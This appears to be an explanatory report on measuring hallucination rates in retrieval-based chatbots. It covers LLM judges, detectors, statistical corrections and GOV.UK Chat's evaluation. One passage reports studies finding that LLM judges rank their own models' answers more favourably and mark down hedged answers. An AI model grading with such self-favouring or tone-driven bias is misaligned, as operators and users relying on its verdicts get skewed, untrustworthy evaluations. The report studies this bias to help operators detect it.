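An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It needs the question, the answer, the source and instructions, but no special training. In 2026 several companies also released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Sol. The table shows results for three of the six judges on 2,675 answers from *RAGTruth*, with costs calculated from the published totals.

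| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per 1,000 answers | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 71.2% | $4.10 | 2.0 seconds |
| Jev | 79.4% | 85.6% | $0.08 | 0.3 seconds |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 96.8% | $0.03 | 0.3 seconds |

All three have a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, but they are suited to different jobs. GPT-6 Sol misses few hallucinations but wrongly flags more than a quarter of sound answers. Perplexity Decider rarely flags a sound answer but misses almost a third of hallucinations.

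Accuracy also depends heavily on the material. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. Their company sells the checker, but they froze it before the test and published its verdict on every claim. Averaged over the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, the checker caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and passed 81.9% of supported ones.

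| Dataset | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth* | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN (summaries of full-length news articles) | 57.9% | 95.0% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 59.5% | 60.5% |

On the news summaries it still beat every other system on the public leaderboard, although it missed 24 of the 57 unsupported claims. One of the commercial models inside it missed 36 when used alone. These summaries were mostly right but had one wrong detail, such as two sides being swapped, and a checker that reads the whole summary at once tends to accept them.

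The best balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact is now about 79.5%, only two points above MiniCheck-7B. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the human labels. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from biographies as true or false and agreed on 73% of them. The small model GPT-5 nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. Even a very good checker can't score much higher on material like this. Short answers with a fixed reference are much easier to check. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same label to 98.2% of 4,160 responses, although both could be making the same mistakes.

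Judges can also do well in narrow tasks. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge that checked for invented software features caught 93% of the hallucinations in 138 human-labelled responses. The published counts imply about five false alarms among the 93 responses without hallucinations, a specificity of about 95%. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers rechecked their labels only where the judge's verdict differed.

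### The same judge with different instructions

Valjakka and colleagues also gave seven LLM judges two versions of the instructions. Under the faithfulness version, the judges were to fail any answer that went beyond the reference answer. Under the factual version, they were to fail only answers with contradictions or false details. The table, calculated from the study's error counts, covers all 900 answers and includes ROUGE-L, an older measure that compares the answer's words with the reference's.

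| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 45% |
| ROUGE-L | 51% | 87% | 30% |
| Entailment classifier | 98.5% | 6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness instructions | 99% | 24% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4, factual instructions | 88% | 85% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness instructions | 89% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual instructions | 86% | 89% | 44% |

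The same judge gave the same answers a hallucination rate of 86% or 48%, depending on its instructions. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the rate barely changed, apparently because it applied the stricter instructions more loosely, so choosing a strong model doesn't determine what will be counted as a hallucination. Extra detail in the answers caused much of the problem. When Valjakka and colleagues removed it in a separate test, the share of correct answers that a faithfulness judge wrongly failed fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

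GOV.UK Chat is supposed to stay within GOV.UK's pages, so the right instructions for an LLM judge would be the ones that test whether its answers are faithful to those pages. A published hallucination rate from an LLM judge means little unless the judge's instructions are published with it.

### Judges that search the web

When there is no source document, the judge has to find its own evidence. FActScore, from 2023, set the pattern by splitting biographies into single facts and checking them against Wikipedia. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes its successors. SAFE searches the web for every fact. VeriScore first discards unverifiable statements, such as opinions. Later versions are mostly designed to save money. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, once another component has gathered the evidence. FaStFact skips the search for claims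 that its model is already confident about, which presumably lets through errors that the checker and the chatbot have in common.

OpenAI used a similar design to test GPT-5 on public prompts. One copy of its o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other copies received the claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. Each batch came with the original question and the full answer, so the checker could see what a word like "it" referred to. This context makes a bad rewrite in the second step less harmful.

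*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates errors where a checker's search misses the evidence from errors where the judge has the evidence but misreads it. Improving one step won't fix errors in the other. The share of errors from each step varies. In *Peerify* (2026), five models checked reviewers' claims about scientific papers, and the researchers sorted 150 of the models' errors by hand. In 83 cases (55%), the model had the right passage but did not label the claim as supported because a small detail was missing. In 54 (36%), the search had missed the passage. The other 13 errors had other causes. Both of the main failures make sound claims look unsupported, so operators using a checker like this would overestimate their application's hallucination rate.

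The opposite error occurs when the evidence itself is wrong. A judge that finds last year's grant page will pass last year's amount.

### Asking the same question several times

Some methods need no outside evidence. They assume that a model's answers will vary more when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. SelfCheckGPT, introduced in 2023, generates several more answers to the same question and looks for sentences in the original answer that the others contradict.

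Semantic entropy measures the disagreement by meaning instead of wording. The software groups answers that entail each other, so that "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as one. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. Ten replies to a question about the amount of the heating grant might give these results (using natural logarithms):

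| Replies | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| £300 ten times | 0 |
| £300 nine times, £400 once | 0.33 |
| £300 four times, £400 three times, £250 three times | 1.09 |
| £400 ten times | 0 |

The check misses the case in the last row, where the model is wrong in the same way every time and so looks exactly like one that is right. This will be common in a RAG application because every reply draws on the same retrieved page, so an out-of-date page would produce ten identical wrong answers.

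Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, provide one of the broadest recent comparisons. They tested 11 existing methods and their own, HalluGuard, which calculates a risk score from the inner workings of the model and so requires access to its parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gets 0.5. They calculated every score twice, first with labels from ROUGE and then with labels from an LLM judge. These are the results for *RAGTruth* questions answered by QwQ-32B, one of the larger models in the comparison:

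| Method | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| FActScore | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The second column is more credible than the first, which the paper's text emphasises. ROUGE-L missed about half of the hallucinations in the Helsinki test, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that an LLM judge's labels matched human ones much more closely. Semantic entropy did little better than guessing when scored against the judge's labels. Neither column uses human labels, and AUROC doesn't show how many errors a method would miss at a given setting, so operators can use these tables to rank the methods but not to predict how well one will work.

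*BEACON* (2026) reports similar results on its test set, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 and versions of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.58. Combining 31 signals of this kind raised the AUROC to 0.82. The weak individual results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that such detectors mostly flag uncertainty. Repeated sampling may still be worth the extra computation when there is nothing to check an answer against, but a RAG application has its source at hand, so a judge that reads the source is the better choice.

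### Favouritism, tone and updates

Companies often use their own models to grade their own models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every judge, even a Qwen model whose answers almost never came first, ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to be responding to a familiar style.

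*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that models that preferred their own answers in earlier studies may simply have been right. The medical study avoids most of this problem by comparing judges on the same answer. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient to their own family of models. This bias is likely to be smaller when a judge only has to compare a claim with a page than when it ranks whole answers by quality. In OpenAI's public-prompt test, o3 graded its own answers and those of gpt-5-thinking. Favouritism towards itself would have helped o3, so it can't explain why the newer model did better. Favouritism towards OpenAI's models could still make both look better than a competitor's model.

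An answer's tone can also affect a judge's verdict. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to questions about common misconceptions. The judge missed 4 of 873 incorrect answers, a sensitivity of 99.5%. It also marked 83 of 980 correct answers as incorrect, a specificity of 91.5%, and these were typically hedged or incomplete. This is better evidence that judges mark down hedged answers than that they overlook confident errors, but either bias makes a confident chatbot look better than a careful one. Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

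The least visible fault comes from updates to the judge model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, and the new Gemma model may have been stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a sensible, specific comment on each. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. Neither study tested hallucination checks, and a yes-or-no verdict may be more stable than a score. But if a service's measured hallucination rate moves by two points in the week its judge is updated, its operators can't tell whether the application or the new judge caused the change.

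Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of items before using a new judge to score anything important. For a hallucination check, the operator could keep a few hundred human-labelled answers and run both versions of the judge on them. If the verdicts differ, the judge's behaviour has changed. If the verdicts match but the hallucination rate in live use has changed, the cause lies in the application or its users' questions.

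### Checking a live service

An operator can estimate the hallucination rate by checking a random sample of answers, but has to check every answer to catch individual errors. At the prices above, a service that gives 100,000 answers a day would pay about $410 a day to check them all with GPT-6 Sol, $8 to check a sample of 2,000 with the same model, or $3 to check them all with Perplexity Decider. Speed also matters if the check runs before the user sees the answer, as GOV.UK Chat's filter does, because users notice a two-second wait.

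One compromise is to have a cheap judge handle the clear cases and send the rest to another model. When Liu, Xue and colleagues sent the cases where Perplexity Decider was least confident to a second decision model, balanced accuracy on *RAGTruth* rose to 84.6%, higher than GPT-6 Sol's, at a small fraction of the cost. They chose the best setting using the same answers, but results on held-out answers were at most about half a point lower. This approach works only if the first judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Across all the tasks in the study, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

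Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, has described the detector it built for its customers' RAG applications. Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, explain that they rejected repeated sampling because it often multiplies costs by 5 to 10, and small classifiers because they begin to fail on long or complex material. Their detector has four steps:

1. A judge model receives the retrieved text under the name "expert advice" and the chatbot's reply under the name "candidate answer", so that it treats the text as the authority.
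2. It lists every disagreement it can find, quotes the relevant words from both sides, and labels each one a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can withdraw a disagreement if the quotations turn out to match.
3. A smaller model converts this list into a fixed format.
4. Ordinary code reads the result and decides whether to flag the answer.

Customers can choose to flag only contradictions, in which case the remark about November would pass. Either way, the detector treats the retrieved text as correct.

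Datadog tested the detector on 2,700 answers from *RAGTruth* and published its sensitivity and its precision (the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination). The last column is an estimate that assumes 35% of the answers contain a hallucination, as in the test by Liu, Xue and colleagues.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's instructions, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 78.8% | 88% |
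| Patronus AI's instructions, GPT-4o | 68.1% | 90.5% | 96% |
| Patronus AI's instructions, Lynx (8B) | 86.1% | 63.7% | 73% |

The first two rows use the same model, so the instructions alone changed sensitivity by 15 points. Datadog's version also had a higher balanced accuracy, about 86%, than the much newer GPT-6 Sol had on nearly the same answers. This may be because Datadog's judge quoted the evidence and reasoned about it before giving a verdict, while GPT-6 Sol had to give its verdict without an explanation. But Datadog, the vendor, ran its own test and may have refined its instructions on similar material.

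Precision would be much lower in most live services, because sound answers far outnumber hallucinated ones. If 2% of a chatbot's answers contained a hallucination, the Datadog detector would flag about seven sound answers for every hallucinated one. The quotations make each alert quicker to check, because a person can compare two short passages in seconds instead of rereading a long document.

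## From flagged answers to a rate with a margin of error

The share of answers that a checker flags rarely equals the true hallucination rate, because every checker misses some hallucinations and flags some sound answers. People can label a sample of answers to measure how often the checker makes each mistake, and standard statistical methods can then correct the flagged share for both.

Suppose that a town council runs a RAG chatbot that answers questions about bins, parking, council tax and benefits. In March it gives 11,000 answers, and an LLM judge checks them all. Two council officers also mark a random 1,000 by hand, and a third settles disagreements. Among the 10,000 answers that the officers don't mark, the judge flags 800, or 8%. The other 1,000 have marks from both:

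| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers: hallucinated | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Officers: sound | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

The judge caught 35 of the 50 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 0.70, and passed 912 of the 950 sound answers, a specificity of 0.96.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The flagged answers consist of hallucinations that the judge caught and false alarms. If *θ* is the true hallucination rate, then

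flagged rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *θ* gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the council's chatbot this is

(0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.66 ≈ 6.1%

About 606 of the 10,000 answers contained a hallucination. The judge flagged 424 of these and missed 182, and it wrongly flagged 376 others.

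Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here because nearly all the answers are sound. A drop of one percentage point in specificity would add about 94 false alarms, while the same drop in sensitivity would remove only six correct flags. The table shows the hallucination rate that an 8% flagged rate would imply with different judges.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.80 |
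|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.96 | 7.1% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.94 | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.92, a chatbot that never hallucinated would produce the same 800 flags. If the specificity were lower, the formula would give a negative rate, which is meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Reporting a negative result as zero would hide that the judge is too inaccurate to measure such a low rate.

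Measuring specificity precisely takes many human marks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the true figure could be from about 91% to 99%. If the council knew its own judge's specificity only to within that range, correcting its 8% could give anything from zero to 10%.

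The formula also fails if the checker never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's comments often described such problems, but the gate failed a conversation only if the software stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, so the true rate could be found only by reading the conversations.

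### Confidence intervals

Even a perfect checker would leave some uncertainty, because another month's sample would contain a different number of errors. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for a share *p* of *n* answers is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The officers found 50 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, which gives 5.0% ± 1.4 percentage points.

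This formula works badly for small samples and rare errors. If the officers had marked 50 answers and found one hallucination, it would have given a range from −1.9% to 5.9%. If they had found none, it would have given zero with no margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations that covered every level of accuracy equally. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For the same number of questions and a true error rate of 5%, they contain it only about 88% of the time.

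They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson for yes-or-no data after running his own simulations. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

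For 1 hallucination in 50 answers, the range is 0.4% to 10.5%, which is wide but includes no impossible rates. For 50 in 1,000, the range is 3.8% to 6.5%, almost the same as the textbook result.

When a sample of *n* answers contains no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 answers is therefore compatible with a hallucination rate of 1%. A council that reads 30 answers before launch and finds no errors has shown only that the rate is probably below 10%.

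### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula gives 6.1%, and the officers' marks alone give 5.0%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two kinds of evidence. It takes the judge's flagged rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge overestimated the rate on the human-marked sample:

8.0% − (7.3% − 5.0%) = 5.7%

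Even a badly biased judge doesn't bias this estimate if the officers' sample is random, because the same bias affects both of the judge's figures and cancels out on average.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the judge only partial weight, *λ*:

rate = human rate + *λ* × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the marked sample)

The judge flagged 8.0% of the unmarked answers and 7.3% of the marked ones, so the officers' sample probably had slightly fewer hallucinations than average. The best weight for this judge is about 0.42, which raises the human rate of 5.0% by 0.42 × 0.7 points, to 5.3%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a well-chosen weight can make the estimate at least as precise as the human marks alone, because a weight of zero would leave the human rate unchanged.

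| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 8.0% | ± 0.5 |
| Correction formula | 6.1% | ± 2.3 |
| Officers' marks alone | 5.0% | ± 1.4 |
| PPI, judge at full weight | 5.7% | ± 1.5 |
| PPI++, judge at weight 0.42 | 5.3% | ± 1.1 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin but is the furthest from the officers' result. The correction formula has the largest margin because it uses the 1,000 human marks only to estimate the judge's accuracy, and not as direct evidence that 50 of those answers were wrong. It also divides by 0.66, which magnifies every sampling error. PPI at full weight does slightly worse than using the human marks alone.

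Research on LLM judges has found much the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that passed 90% of correct answers and caught 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals from the correction formula did so about 95% of the time. But they also tested seven real judges on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and for every judge, an estimate made directly from human votes would have been more precise than one that used the same number of votes to correct the judge. On an easier set of comparisons, a judge was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise. By their formula, at a hallucination rate of 5%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both to make the correction worthwhile, and few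 of the judges tested on hallucinations come close to that.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples PPI is always more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. On another set of real votes, their 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with the correction formula, which is almost useless. However, each estimate used only 41 to 49 human votes, and a textbook interval from those votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges, which were weak, apparently added no precision.

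A good judge does save some work. With *m* human-marked answers out of *N* in total, Arawjo gives the value of each human mark as

1 / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. For the council, *ρ*² is about 0.31, so 1,000 marks do the work of roughly 1,400. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2, so this one is borderline.

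His software also requires at least 15 human marks before it reports a corrected result. That minimum is far too low for hallucinations, because at a rate of 5% nearly half of random samples of 15 would contain none. His warning that high agreement does not justify using raw scores is more relevant here. The council's judge agreed with the officers on 94.7% of answers, yet it flagged 73 answers, while the officers found 50 hallucinations.

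### Reusing old marks

Marking 1,000 answers every month is expensive, so the council may want to reuse March's marks in April. Suppose the judge flags 9.4% of April's answers. If its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the correction formula gives 8.2%, which is right on average. Subtracting March's difference of 2.3 points, as PPI would, gives 7.1%, which is too low. The difference shrinks when there are more hallucinations, because the judge misses more of them and has fewer sound answers to flag wrongly. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it still works when the error rate changes.

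The correction stops working when the judge's accuracy changes, which can easily happen if the council switches to a different model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler used one set of human marks to correct both models' scores, Gemma came out behind Qwen by 33 points with one judge and 22 with another, and neither 95% interval included zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate marks for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. Biology was the worse of the two subjects in the main test, but the correction also gave a false winner in mathematics, where the models were almost tied.

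Such differences can come from something as minor as how a model formats numbers. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector wrongly flagged 13% of the sound cases for one type of hallucination. Six of its seven false alarms came from a single model, which had copied the right figures from the source but written them in forms, such as "$5 million", that confused the detector. A service that changes its chatbot's model therefore needs new human marks.

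The officers make mistakes too. If they had missed a fifth of the hallucinations and raised no false alarms, the true number in their sample would be about 62 instead of 50, and the rate about 6.3%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a single mark per answer is generally not enough to determine the true rate when nobody knows how reliable the markers are. If experts re-mark some of the answers, their marks can be used to estimate the officers' sensitivity and specificity and correct the rate for the officers' errors.

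### How many answers to check

Rearranging the textbook interval gives the number of human-marked answers needed for a margin of *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a hallucination rate near 5% with a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes a sample of 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Detecting a change takes more answers than measuring a single rate, because both periods have sampling error. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each period needs about

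*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Aim | Answers to mark |
|---|---|
| Measure 5% to within 2 points | 460 |
| Measure 5% to within 1 point | 1,825 |
| Measure 5% to within 0.5 points | 7,300 |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 10% | 430 in each period |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 7% | 2,200 in each period |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 6% | 8,200 in each period |

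With 1,000 hand-marked answers a month, the council would miss a rise from 5% to 7% about half the time. The same rise would increase the judge's flagged rate from 7.3% to 8.6%, which the council could detect with about 6,600 machine-marked answers a month, fewer than the judge already checks. But if the judge's specificity fell by one point, the flagged rate would rise by almost one point, and the corrected rate would appear to rise by 1.4 points. A jump in flags is therefore a good reason to mark more answers by hand, though it is weak evidence that the chatbot has become worse.

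Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose that on 1,000 test questions the old version hallucinates in 70 answers and the new one in 50, and that 40 of these failures are on the same questions. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples gives an improvement of 2.0 ± 2.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the versions differ on only 40 questions, with the new one better on 30 and worse on 10. Calculating the margin of error from the question-by-question differences narrows it to ± 1.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends the method wherever possible.

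### Conversations and repeated runs

All these formulas assume that answers are independent of each other. Answers in the same conversation usually aren't, because they often concern the same subject and draw on the same web page. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

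If conversations contain *k* answers each, and *r* is the correlation between answers in the same conversation, then *n* answers carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ren and colleagues' counts for real conversations give a correlation of about 0.56. If the council's answers were equally alike, and its officers had read 250 whole conversations of four answers each, their 1,000 marks would have been worth only about 370. The margin would have been 2.2 points instead of 1.4. Drawing single answers at random from the whole month avoids most of this loss, although the officers still have to read the earlier messages to understand each answer.

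The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a margin of error for grouped data. A program randomly draws as many conversations as the original sample contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole scientific papers this way, and drew a new sensitivity and specificity for the judge in each round. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, also redrew its human-marked examples each time. Both margins therefore include the uncertainty about the judge. The method needs a reasonably large sample, and Arawjo advises against it for fewer than 100 items.

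Asking the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. A chatbot may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so testers often ask each question several times. If the council asks 200 test questions five times each and the chatbot gets the same ten wrong every time, the 800 extra answers add no information about the overall rate. The margin of error is then 3.0 points, as for 200 answers, not the 1.4 points that the textbook formula gives for 1,000. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, includes a correction for this mistake.

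Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the margin from the 200 averages. In his example, where questions range evenly from hopeless to easy, running every question a second time reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance, so adding new questions is usually more effective than repeating old ones. He also advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being measured.

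### Sampling risky topics more heavily

A wrong answer about benefits can cost a resident far more than a wrong answer about bins. If benefits make up 10% of the chatbot's answers, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 of them. The officers could instead mark 500 answers about benefits and 500 about everything else:

| Topic | Share of all answers | Marked | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
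| Benefits | 10% | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| Everything else | 90% | 500 | 20 | 4% |

The raw total, 90 out of 1,000, suggests a rate of 9%, which is far too high because half the sample is about benefits. Weighting each topic by its real share gives

0.10 × 14% + 0.90 × 4% = 5.0%

The margin for benefits shrinks from about 6.8 points to 3.0, while the margin for the whole service grows only from 1.4 to 1.6. This is a good trade for a council that worries mostly about benefits.

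The same method works with the judge's flags. If the officers marked 250 flagged answers and 750 unflagged ones, and weighted the two groups by their actual shares of all answers, the margin for the whole service would be about 1.0 point. That is slightly smaller than the margin from PPI++ with a simple random sample, because the officers would mark more of the answers that could easily be right or wrong.

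Weighting works only if the council records how likely each answer was to be chosen. If officers just mark the answers that look suspicious, nobody can calculate the weights afterwards. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people mark next. An officer who finds three errors about parking and then looks for more breaks that assumption, so the council would need one of the newer methods that allow for this.

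### What a published rate should state

Many published results come with no margin at all. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks in which only 16% reported any statistics. Miller asks for the number of questions, the number of groups they belong to, and the standard error. Fiedler's checklist adds the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the method of correction, and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers. Readers also need to know what the rate is a share of. A complete statement from the council might look like this:

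| What to state | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of an error | Any claim that the council's web pages don't support, with omissions reported separately |
| Unit and denominator | Share of answers with at least one such claim, with abstentions left out and their number given |
| System and period | The chatbot's model, version and instructions, for 1–31 March |
| Sample | 1,000 answers drawn at random from 11,000, with the number of conversations and any weights |
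| Human marking | Two officers per answer, with a third settling disagreements, and how often the first two agreed |
| Machine marking | The judge's model, version and full instructions |
| Judge's accuracy | Caught 35 of 50 hallucinations and passed 912 of 950 sound answers, all from this chatbot in March |
| Uncorrected rate | 8.0% of 10,000 answers |
| Corrected rate | 5.3%, using PPI++ |
| 95% interval | 4.1% to 6.4%, including sampling error and the judge's mistakes but not the officers' |

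The council should also choose its method before it sees the results. The same month of data produced five estimates between 5.0% and 8.0%, and an operator who calculated them all first could publish whichever looked best.

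## Measured rates in public services

GOV.UK Chat is the best documented chatbot in any public service, because the Government Digital Service has reported on it at every stage from first prototype to launch. But nobody outside the team can work out its hallucination rate, because the published accuracy figure also counts incomplete answers as failures.

### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

The team built the first version in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Colleagues across government tried to provoke unwanted responses, a dozen users tested it, and the team then invited 1,000 people to try it. Experts checked a sample of the answers for accuracy and completeness. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. It also reports a few hallucinations, mostly in replies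 to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, but the team did not publish a rate.

Users were happier with the responses than the experts were. Nearly 70% of the 157 users who answered a survey found the responses useful. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. User ratings, like complaints, are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Some questions failed because the relevant page was too long for the system to handle. The team later split pages into sections, gave current and authoritative pages more weight in the search, and added the router and the filters. It set six criteria for judging such changes:

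| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answers stick to the GOV.UK content the system retrieved |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK |
| Factual completeness | Answers include all necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
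| Reputational safety | The system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content |

The team aimed for each change to improve at least one criterion without worsening another, which rules out raising accuracy by declining hard questions.

The Government Digital Service checks whether a system meets the criteria in three ways. LLM judges and other software grade new versions on questions with known answers. Subject experts and content designers read logged conversations to find failures. Once a version is live, software monitors it and flags possible problems for people to review.

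Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives their size:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Sample reviewed for quality | 1,084 questions and answers | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, which the team attributes to its data scientists' work and to better language models. The post does not identify the sample behind either percentage. If each sample was about as large as those in the table, the margins of error would be roughly two points, so chance could not explain a 14-point rise. Part of the rise could still come from a change in the questions, because people testing an app may ask about different things than an early benchmark covered.

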